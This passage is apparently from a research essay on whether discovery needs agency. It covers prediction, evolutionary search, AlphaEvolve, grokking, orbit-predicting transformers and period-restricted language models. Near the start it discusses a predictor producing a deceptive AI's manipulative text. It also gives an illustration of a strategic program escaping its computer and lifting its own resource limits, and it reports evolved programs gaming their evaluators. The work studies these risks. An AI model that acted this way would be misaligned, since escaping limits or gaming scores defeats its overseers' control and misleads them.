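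A predictor can also produce an agent's words without sharing the agent's goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of asking a predictor for a complete solution to alignment, dated one year from now. The predictor might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. Even a rough prediction of such a text could be dangerous, although the only goals involved would be those of the predicted author.

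Two networks, one with goals and one without, can behave identically throughout training. Which one results depends on the kinds of solution training tends to favour, and according to *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, researchers do not understand these tendencies well. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that goal-directed predictors are rare among accurate ones. The evidence so far does not show that prediction alone gives a model goals, but the tests are too indirect to rule it out.

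### Absorb it or keep it apart

Benson-Tilsen argues that a mind's values shift if it completely absorbs new understanding. If it keeps the understanding almost entirely apart, the understanding comes with other agency, which then conflicts with the mind. He concludes that a mind that gains a great deal of understanding must accept either a large change in its values or a large conflict.

He expects absorption to shift values because values depend on concepts. For example, doctors have long held that they must not take vital organs from a living person. It was usually clear who was alive when the heart, breathing and brain all stopped within minutes. Then ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. The old rule did not determine whether such a patient was alive, so doctors and legislators had to make a choice that their earlier values left open.

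Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that the change is unavoidable. A mind could choose to act on its new understanding only when the consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. Surgeons who followed this policy would take organs only after the heart and brain had both stopped. They would keep their old values but give up some of the benefit of the new technology.

*Ah Motiva 2* describes values that might survive new understanding because they concern a process. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They don't need to know in advance what the budget should be. But if the parliament cannot understand a powerful new technology, those who do understand it may take over. A process value can therefore remain stable only if the process can absorb new ways of thinking.

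The other half of the dilemma assumes that understanding a mind keeps separate has agency of its own. An unread physics textbook is separate from its owner's thinking but has no agency, though a rival could use it. Scientists first studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and in the hope of abundant energy, and their work made nuclear weapons possible. So keeping understanding separate can be dangerous even if it creates no new agent, because existing agents may be able to use it. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the answer is to integrate new understanding, and that human values must somehow be compatible with doing so.

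### Making possible and bringing about

If agency tends to accompany understanding, a machine might still be safe if it only made things possible and left people to act. The order of events sometimes makes this distinction clear. A speed cuber has to work out which turns will solve a Rubik's cube before she can solve it. But she can also think with the cube in her hands, trying some turns and undoing them, which mixes the working out with the doing. Planning is easier to separate when people build a complicated house, because they look at the site, go elsewhere to think and draw, and come back to build, although looking at the site may already involve digging test pits.

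Benson-Tilsen gives further reasons to think the distinction may not hold. Thinking is a kind of action, and there may be no clear boundary between internal and external actions. What a piece of understanding does also depends on the rest of the mind, so nobody can pick out the parts that only make things possible without first understanding the whole mind. These reasons show that the boundary is blurred, but it can still be useful. An architect's drawings have some effect on the world, but anyone who dislikes them can throw them away much more easily than demolish the house.

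His proposal to measure the difference by how many goals a piece of behaviour helps with has another problem. It would count seizing a billion dollars as making things possible, because the money would reduce the remaining work for a great many goals. The measure works better for a road atlas, which helps with journeys in every direction, and for driving north, which helps with only some of them. It also matters who gains the new possibilities, since the atlas helps anyone who reads it while the money helps only whoever controls it.

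### How strategic behaviour might spread

Even a mind that can achieve many hard goals without pushing for any of them might not remain harmless. In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen writes that a little "strategicness" could collapse such a mind into one that optimises the world. He had compared the danger to a wildfire, with the mind accumulating abilities as a forest accumulates dry wood. If one part starts choosing actions to steer the distant future, it can use the abilities around it, and each one makes it better at gaining control of the next. He argues that the other parts won't resist, because they don't push for goals.

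In his deliberately unrealistic illustration, a small strategic program finds a programming tool and uses it to explore its computer. It learns about the outside world by making requests that appear to come from other programs, then removes the limits on its memory and computing time. Nobody has to add much knowledge, because most of what the program needs is already there.

Benson-Tilsen calls the argument "very far from being watertight". He suggests that a creative mind might have to protect itself against takeovers to stay open to new ideas. A commenter objected that a mind can lack goals as a whole while some of its parts push strongly for particular things. One part might do nothing except stop any program from exceeding its share of memory. It could do this without understanding strategy, though a capable intruder might find a flaw in it.

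The argument also doesn't explain where the strategic part comes from. But if one appears, the concern is serious, because the qualities that make understanding valuable also make it easy for a strategic part to take that understanding over. Possessing an idea means being able to use it for new purposes, and a strategic part would have new purposes. Results stored in separate files are harder to take over than abilities the rest of the system can call on directly, but they are also less useful until somebody integrates them.

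### Discovery or use?

Only the argument about searches and part of the argument about extending ideas concern discovery itself. The rest concern what happens once a mind relies on its new understanding, absorbs it or makes it available to a strategic part of itself. People could apply much of the new understanding themselves, as long as they can keep up with what the search finds.

None of these arguments shows that a search must have goals before it can discover anything. The argument about searches is that agency could be a by-product of discovery, and it could be dangerous even if it contributed nothing to the result. This is most worrying for very general searches that reward short programs and ignore running time. Searches for answers to particular questions, with limits on computation and checks on the results, are less likely to find a program that is itself a searcher, although they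 may miss the broadest new ideas.

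## Variation and selection without a designer

Natural selection is the clearest case of discovery without an agent. It has no goals and no foresight, yet it produced eyes, wings and brains. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described it as one example of a general process that he called *blind variation and selective retention*. The process has three parts:

1. Something produces variants, as mistakes in copying DNA do.
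2. Something selects among the variants in a consistent way. In nature, some leave more offspring than others.
3. Something keeps the selected variants and copies them, so that the next round of variation starts from them.

Variation is blind if a variant's usefulness does not make it more likely to appear. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing each one to a virus. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, many cultures had few or none, and some had a very large number. In the cultures with the most survivors, a resistant mutant had appeared early and multiplied before the virus was added.

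People don't usually search blindly, but Campbell argued that the shortcuts they use come from earlier variation and selection. Someone in a lighted room can find the door without bumping into the walls because eyes evolved, which let a person check a path without walking it. He thought of reasoning as more trial and error, with imagined actions in place of real ones. Principia Cybernetica Web summarises his framework as saying that the processes that generate new knowledge are blind at the lowest level.

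Campbell also claimed that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes this claim and warns that such a theory may be true merely by definition. If an increase in knowledge is genuine only when nobody could have foreseen it, whatever produced it must have been blind. Gabora (2013) objects that the scheme doesn't fit human creative work. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each one changes the standards for judging the next, so the sketches aren't rivals in a single generation. But natural selection can be a non-agentic route to discovery even if Campbell was wrong about artists.

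### An immune system that people made into a tool

Many bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR, which works in four steps:

1. A virus injects its DNA. If the bacterium survives, its proteins may capture a short piece of that DNA and insert it into a special stretch of the bacterium's own.
2. The bacterium copies the stored pieces into RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA.
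3. A cutting protein, which in some species is Cas9, picks up one of these RNA guides. It cuts any DNA that matches about 20 letters of the guide and has a short marker sequence beside the match.
4. When the bacterium divides, its descendants inherit the stored pieces.

Natural selection produced a general mechanism here, not just a defence against one virus. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible 20-letter guides, and the same protein can use most of them. Selection probably favoured this generality because viruses keep changing, so a bacterium that can record new attackers stays protected when a fixed defence would soon fail. Varied problems might favour a general method in an agent too. The guides come from the virus rather than from blind guesses, so blind variation had produced one of Campbell's shortcuts, a system that takes information directly from its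 surroundings.

People had to do much more work before CRISPR could edit genes. In 2005 biologists reported that the stored pieces matched viral DNA, and in 2007 an experiment with a yogurt-making bacterium confirmed that they gave resistance. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues joined the two RNA molecules that Cas9 needs into a single guide that a laboratory can make to order, and used it to cut DNA at sites they chose. Other researchers then got the system working in human cells, where the cell's own repair of the cut can disable a gene or insert a new sequence. In late 2023 regulators approved a CRISPR-based treatment for sickle cell disease.

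Natural selection on bacteria would not have led to these steps, because treating a human blood disease does not benefit a bacterium. Benson-Tilsen saw this limit in creative non-minds. People possess the mechanism and can use it for purposes other than the one it serves in bacteria. It could already do most of what those purposes require, but people had to recognise this and find out how to use it.

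### Does creativity take an agent?

Philosophers disagree about whether a process like this is creative. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) describes the standard view, that a creative product must be original, valuable and the result of an intentional process. Berys Gaut, whom the paper quotes, points out that oysters produce new pearls and movements of the Earth's crust produce unique diamonds, but nobody calls either creative. He thinks this is because we praise creativity, and we praise only agents and their products. Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes similarly argue that praise is inappropriate for anything that isn't responsible for what it does.

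Gaut says creative agents work with *flair*. They have a purpose, understand their materials, use judgement and assess the work as they go. Currie and Turner's example is Georges de Mestral, a Swiss engineer who in 1941 became fascinated by the burrs that stuck to his trousers and his dog. He spent roughly eight years developing a synthetic version, which he called Velcro. His early cotton fastener wore out quickly, so he switched to nylon.

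Gaut accepts that people often create by using their imagination, but denies that creativity requires it. Currie and Turner reply that they think the same is true of purpose and understanding. Evolution combines existing things when organisms reproduce sexually or bacteria exchange genes. It also explores possibilities by mutation and selection, and occasionally opens up new ones, as when multicellular organisms became able to give different cells different jobs. Evolution differs from an accidental spill of paint because selection makes the results fit their surroundings. Currie and Turner would prefer a single concept of creativity that covers both evolution and de Mestral, but they say that recognising two, one with goals and one without, would already be a major concession.

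The dispute is largely about who deserves praise, which has little bearing on whether evolution discovers anything. Both sides can agree that CRISPR was new and valuable. But flair, as Gaut describes it, does give agents a practical advantage. De Mestral could abandon cotton because he understood what was wrong with it, and he could judge which materials were worth trying next. Natural selection rejects a variant only after an organism has carried it. This supports the claim that agency makes discovery easier, but not the claim that discovery requires it.

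### Improving wheels and bows without understanding them

Human technology might also improve through selection, without anyone understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille, in an experiment published in 2019, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 wheels. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds.

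Two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights near the centre make it easier to spin, and weights placed off balance in the right direction give it a better start. To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their last attempts, the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth people averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The highest possible speed was around 154. But the average understanding score hardly changed, from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5. In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably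 because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they explain that each question had three options, "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" and "No difference", and that "No difference" was always wrong. Participants who expected each option to be right equally often could have lost about a third of the marks. Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two longer tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Understanding also rose in a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, in which participants received incomplete or degraded information about earlier wheels.

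A third group, in Gothenburg, ran the experiment with 90 participants. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, report that participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and that better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the original kind of test were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures skill at comparing wheels, whereas participants had practised building them. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, perhaps because those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

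So the Lille result is weak evidence that participants learned nothing about how the wheel worked. But the replies don't show that better understanding caused the faster wheels, since experience with fast wheels could have improved the theories. In all three experiments, participants were also trying to make the wheel go faster. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the Lille study, told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random", and noted that they had avoided adjustments that made the wheel worse. The Lille experiment therefore shows at most that people with a goal can improve something without knowing why it works.

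Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes their interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania. The researchers asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the bow. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and older men didn't understand more than younger ones. Some design choices seemed to follow custom. This is better evidence than the wheel that a complex tool can improve with only partial understanding, because the Hadza use these bows to get food. But the interviews can't show how much the people who first introduced each feature understood.

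### The cost of blind search

A program can also search with no understanding of its problem. The most thorough method is *universal search*, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs every possible program, and halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. If a program of ℓ bits can produce and check a solution in t steps, the whole search takes at most roughly

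2^ℓ × t

steps. Each extra bit therefore doubles the cost. For a 100-bit program, which is about as much information as a dozen characters of ordinary text, the search needs about 10³⁰ tries. A machine that made a billion billion tries a second would take around 40,000 years. For 110 bits it would take about 41 million.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that much of hypothesis creation can "in some sense in principle" reduce to universal computation plus inference. But the arithmetic shows that universal search is too slow for anyone who wants a new idea soon. Like the program that prints every string of letters, it counts only against the claim that agency is logically required.

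Natural selection needs far fewer tries than blind guessing when partial solutions are useful. Suppose the task is to find a particular string of 100 bits, and each guess is scored by how many bits are right. A process that starts with a random string, flips one random bit at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 450 tries on average, even though the variation is still blind. Eyes could evolve in this way because a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful without a lens, and a cup-shaped patch is more useful than a flat one. If only the complete string scores better than a random guess, the search again needs about 10³⁰ tries.

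### Dropping the objective

Partial scores can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method favours networks whose robot finishes near the exit, so in a maze with a dead end close to the exit, it keeps breeding networks that get the robot stuck in the dead end.

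Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit. It records where each robot finishes and favours those that finish far from where other robots have. A robot that goes down a new corridor is therefore favoured even if the corridor leads away from the exit, and its descendants may go further. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the exit and 4 when they were selected at random. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and rewarding closeness needed about 56,000. According to a post for the BEACON Center, rewarding simulated two-legged robots for walking or falling in new ways also worked better than rewarding them for the distance they walked.

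Novelty search is a crude form of curiosity that needs no goals about the world, but people still have to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared finishing positions, which are what matters in a maze. If they had compared the robots' wheel movements, the search might have kept finding new ways to move without leaving the start. Novelty search did badly when they removed part of the outer wall, because robots could keep finishing in new places outside the maze. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tried a task with many more possible behaviours and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for success. Selecting for novelty worked better as an addition to an ordinary objective, to keep the population varied.

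The researchers also used the objective at the end, stopping each run when a robot reached the exit. Without some such test, they would have had a long list of new behaviours with nothing to mark the successful one. So dropping the objective can help a search find something valuable, but it doesn't help anyone recognise it.

### Evolving programs with a language model

Since 2023, researchers have combined selection with language models. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published that year, evolved short programs that build mathematical objects. One task was to find large *cap sets*, sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

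Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can change much longer programs. The loop is as follows:

1. People write a starting program and mark the parts that may change. They also write an *evaluator*, a program that scores each version.
2. The system chooses some earlier versions, mostly good ones, and shows them to a language model.
3. The model suggests changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
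5. The system stores the version and its score in a database, which also preserves some variety. It then returns to step 2.

In Campbell's terms, the language model produces the variation, the evaluator selects and the database retains. But the variation is far from blind, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. If it gives a useful 100-bit change a probability of one in a million, the search needs about a million tries instead of 10³⁰. The search itself has no goals about the world, but it is feasible largely because the model learned from what agents wrote.

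AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The saving grows with size, because AlphaEvolve's method also works when each entry is itself a matrix. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, repeating it five times takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's. An older method needs only 46 for 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers, but it can't be repeated in this way. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, other researchers found a 48-multiplication method that didn't need complex numbers.

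AlphaEvolve evolved a better program for finding multiplication methods, rather than the multiplication method itself. So the loop can improve search methods as well as answers. But DeepMind's researchers chose the problem, supplied a standard search program to start from, and wrote the evaluator.

Later systems have mainly made the loop more efficient or more adaptable. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, improved on AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only about 150 programs. TTT-Discover (2026) also continues to train the language model on the scores for the problem at hand, so that the model's proposals improve during the search. Both systems still depend on an evaluator that can score each attempt.

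A flawed evaluator can spoil the result. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes many occasions on which evolution met researchers' criteria as written but not as intended. One program was supposed to repair faulty code for sorting lists, but the test checked only whether the output was in order. It evolved code that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they too had to guard against solutions that exploited loopholes in the scoring. These searches could mislead their users without wanting anything, because selection kept whatever scored well.

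### Concepts or answers?

So far, program evolution has mostly produced answers to problems that people set. The answers can contain something more general, but usually a person has had to notice it. In work on cap sets, researchers read one of FunSearch's programs and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates the same way. They used this symmetry to narrow the search, which then found better constructions. The program already contained the pattern, but FunSearch had no way to apply it to the next problem, so in Benson-Tilsen's terms only people possessed it.

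Machines are starting to do some of this work. In several of the 67 problems that Tao and his colleagues studied, AlphaEvolve turned solutions for a few sizes into a formula for every size. In one case, other AI systems then proved the formula and checked the proof. But people had posed the problems that these formulas solve.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to searching for concepts. It starts with a small mathematical theory and can add a definition, a conjecture or a proof at each step. It has no final problem to solve, so it needs a measure of which additions are interesting. The researchers used a language model to evolve such measures, and judged them by how well they led the system to concepts that mathematicians already know. People therefore don't have to write the measure themselves, but its selection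 still depends on existing human concepts. There is no list of concepts new to humanity that could be used in the same way. A possible substitute is to keep definitions that shorten proofs across many unrelated problems, but someone would have to supply the problems or a rule for generating them.

Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* distinguishes evolution that explores a space of possible behaviours from evolution that expands or transforms the space. AlphaEvolve mostly explores, though its space is enormous because users can ask for almost any program. Natural selection has done all three. It also had no fixed evaluator, because each new organism changed the conditions in which others had to survive. That probably helped it keep producing new kinds of structure, but it also meant that nothing directed it towards structure people would want.

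Natural selection also led to the most general concepts that we know of, including truth, but only indirectly, by producing the humans who came up with them. This fits Benson-Tilsen's suspicion, since after about four billion years the only known route from selection to the idea of truth went through agents. But this is a single, biased history. Natural selection keeps only what survives and reproduces, so it produced minds in organisms that had to act on the world to stay alive, and never an inquirer without needs.

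Variation and selection can discover mechanisms, and solutions to problems that have a reliable test, without an agent. With a good enough source of variation, they can now do so in days. For general concepts, the main obstacle is that people can't yet write an evaluator that recognises a good concept before anyone has found a use for it. It is not known whether such an evaluator would need goals about the world.

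## Prediction as a route to new understanding

Unlike a search that evolves programs, a predictor doesn't need people to write an evaluator, because the next piece of data shows how good its last guess was. If predicting well requires understanding, training on enough data might produce understanding in a system with no goals about the world. But a predictor might also rely on shortcuts that work only for data like those it has already seen.

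### Addition on a circle

In one small case, researchers could follow the whole method that a network had learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

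At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had learned the following method:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles using the identities

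   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

3. For each possible answer c, it calculates

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results with certain weights, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For 100 + 50, the right answer of 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns for every k, so all five cosines are 1 and, with equal weights, the total is 5. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. With k = 14 alone, 38 would have scored 0.71 against 1 for the right answer, so using several values of k separates the two much more clearly.

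Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key values of k, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of possible values.

The network had been given no information about angles, so the method was new to it. But the identities had been in textbooks for centuries, which is partly why the researchers could recognise them.

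A memorised table predicts the training answers perfectly, so predicting them was not enough to produce this method. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the numbers that make up the network and so penalises solutions that need large ones. Without this or a similar pressure, the network never moved beyond memorising.

### Good orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a harder test. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses,

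F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict the next position in simulated solar systems. The training data covered 10 million solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of 1,000 positions. On solar systems that were not in the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

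Someone who knows Newton's law can work out many forces from a few examples. So Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on 1% of the forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

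A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, just as heavy and light stones fall together, so nobody could work out the full force from positions alone. To keep the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. Only the effect of distance remained to be worked out, but the formulas were still wrong.

Researchers trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. But when trained further to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces on the wrong squares while still getting the set of legal next moves right. This suggests that they had learned only as much about the board as predicting moves required.

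This partial knowledge of the board was still useful for other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could later judge which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. So "shortcuts" is too harsh a description of what the first transformer had learned.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 the positions of the bodies in five solar systems and a few of the forces. The models mostly did badly at predicting the remaining forces. They could all have stated Newton's law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this partly tested whether they would recognise when to use the law.

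### Changing what the model sees

Some of the failure came from how the researchers encoded the positions. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave the network an unrelated random code for each bin, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned only roughly where the bins lie relative to each other. Without knowing this accurately, it could hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

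Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could use. With 100, the network's internal states encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true.

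The reason for the difference is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given two positions of a planet has every term on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, so it has to compute the sun's pull to predict the next position. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

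The task was easier because every sun in these simulations had the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out how strongly the sun pulled. More importantly, the networks with longer histories made better predictions, so anyone choosing a network by accuracy would have chosen one that used Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they acknowledge that they had to know about force to look for it inside the network.

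Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original bins and the training on next positions, but added further targets. One version also had to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). The model didn't use these estimates when forecasting, so the extra target must have changed what it learned about motion. Another version used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal states would change. After brief extra training on forces, its predicted force directions scored 0.54 for agreement with the true ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the basic model. That result comes from a single run of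 the original training.

These studies show that a predictor can learn more of the underlying physics with a better set-up. But people chose the set-up using their knowledge of the physics, which nobody could do for an unknown law. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a more general aid that doesn't require the designer to know any laws. The network learns to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

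### Language models that have read only old text

A language model that explains relativity is almost certainly repeating what people wrote. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to pretend it is 1900 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

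The largest such model is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026, according to Willison (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They compared several historical models with a modern one on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

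| Model | Date of text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Some of the questions probably rely on later science, which is unfair to the older models. Even so, a model that does little better than guessing on school science is unlikely to discover relativity, and its failure would be little evidence of what a better predictor could do. The shortage of old text is a serious obstacle. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times the number in TypewriterLM's collection. In *Introducing talkie*, the developers say they plan to scale up considerably.

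A success would also be hard to trust, because old books often come with modern catalogue entries and editors' notes, a few of which can reveal later events. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie can name the US president of 1936, and that an early version of TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes prints "Digitized by Google". To test for leakage themselves, they measured how surprising 2,344 historical events were to various models. Measured surprise was higher for events after the historical models' cut-off dates, as expected, but stayed fairly level for a modern model.

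The most direct attempt at a later discovery builds on GPT-1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that reads about an observation 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and then has to reason about why the old physics fails. This version had extra training on physics texts, followed by reward training. It scored 0.58 on its physics test, and a later version did better. Because of the extra training, the result can't be attributed entirely to predicting general text. The observations were also chosen by people who knew the later physics, while physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories.

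Nobody has yet shown that a model trained only to predict old text made a major discovery that came after that text. The training text of a related model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein published special relativity, so it includes some of the work he built on. A convincing result would need a much stronger model and clean data, and the model would have to find the important problem itself.

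### Do language models only pass things on?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks people who look to language models for discoveries misunderstand what the models are. She compares them to writing, printing and libraries, which let people learn from one another but don't make discoveries. In a 2023 paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik distinguished transmission, which copies what other people know, from innovation, which requires finding out about the world. They argued that even young children innovate in ways language models could not yet match.

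In one of their experiments, people had to do a task without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. For this task, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. A ruler is the object people most often associate with a compass, but they can draw a circle by tracing round the teapot. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 95%. Five language models given the same problems as text scored between 8% and 75%. When asked only which objects went together, the models did about as well as people.

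The 2023 comparison supports a weaker claim than Gopnik's. The best model was only ten percentage points behind the children, and all five models are now several generations old. All five had learned mainly by predicting text, yet their scores ranged from 8% to 75%, which suggests that the problem lay in those particular models. But a perfect score today would not show that language models can make discoveries, because tracing round a teapot is new at most to the person who thinks of it, and a model could have read about something similar.

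Gopnik's general point is stronger as a claim about where new information comes from. A model trained on text cannot learn from a measurement that nobody has recorded, whereas children try things and see what happens. But an experimenter need not have goals about the world, as with the two lights. Also, not all predictors learn from people. The orbit models learned from positions, so if one had found a new law, it would not have been passing on anyone's knowledge.

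### Does reward training add new abilities?

Most language models that are good at mathematics were trained with rewards on problems with known answers, as well as on prediction. If reward training adds new abilities, prediction was not enough to produce them. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, prediction had already produced more ability than was apparent.

Researchers investigate this with a measure called *pass at k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model, trained only on prediction, solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After reward training, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

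| | Average pass at 1 | Average pass at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 99.5% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

Reward training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has reduced the range of problems the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found this pattern in real models. The reward-trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning found in the reward-trained models' answers. Six methods of reward training gave similar results. However, training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers could add new patterns of reasoning. This fits Gopnik's view that imitation is good at passing on what another mind already has.

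With enough attempts, however, pass at k also counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a question would have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They reported that, by this measure, reward training helped whatever the number of attempts.

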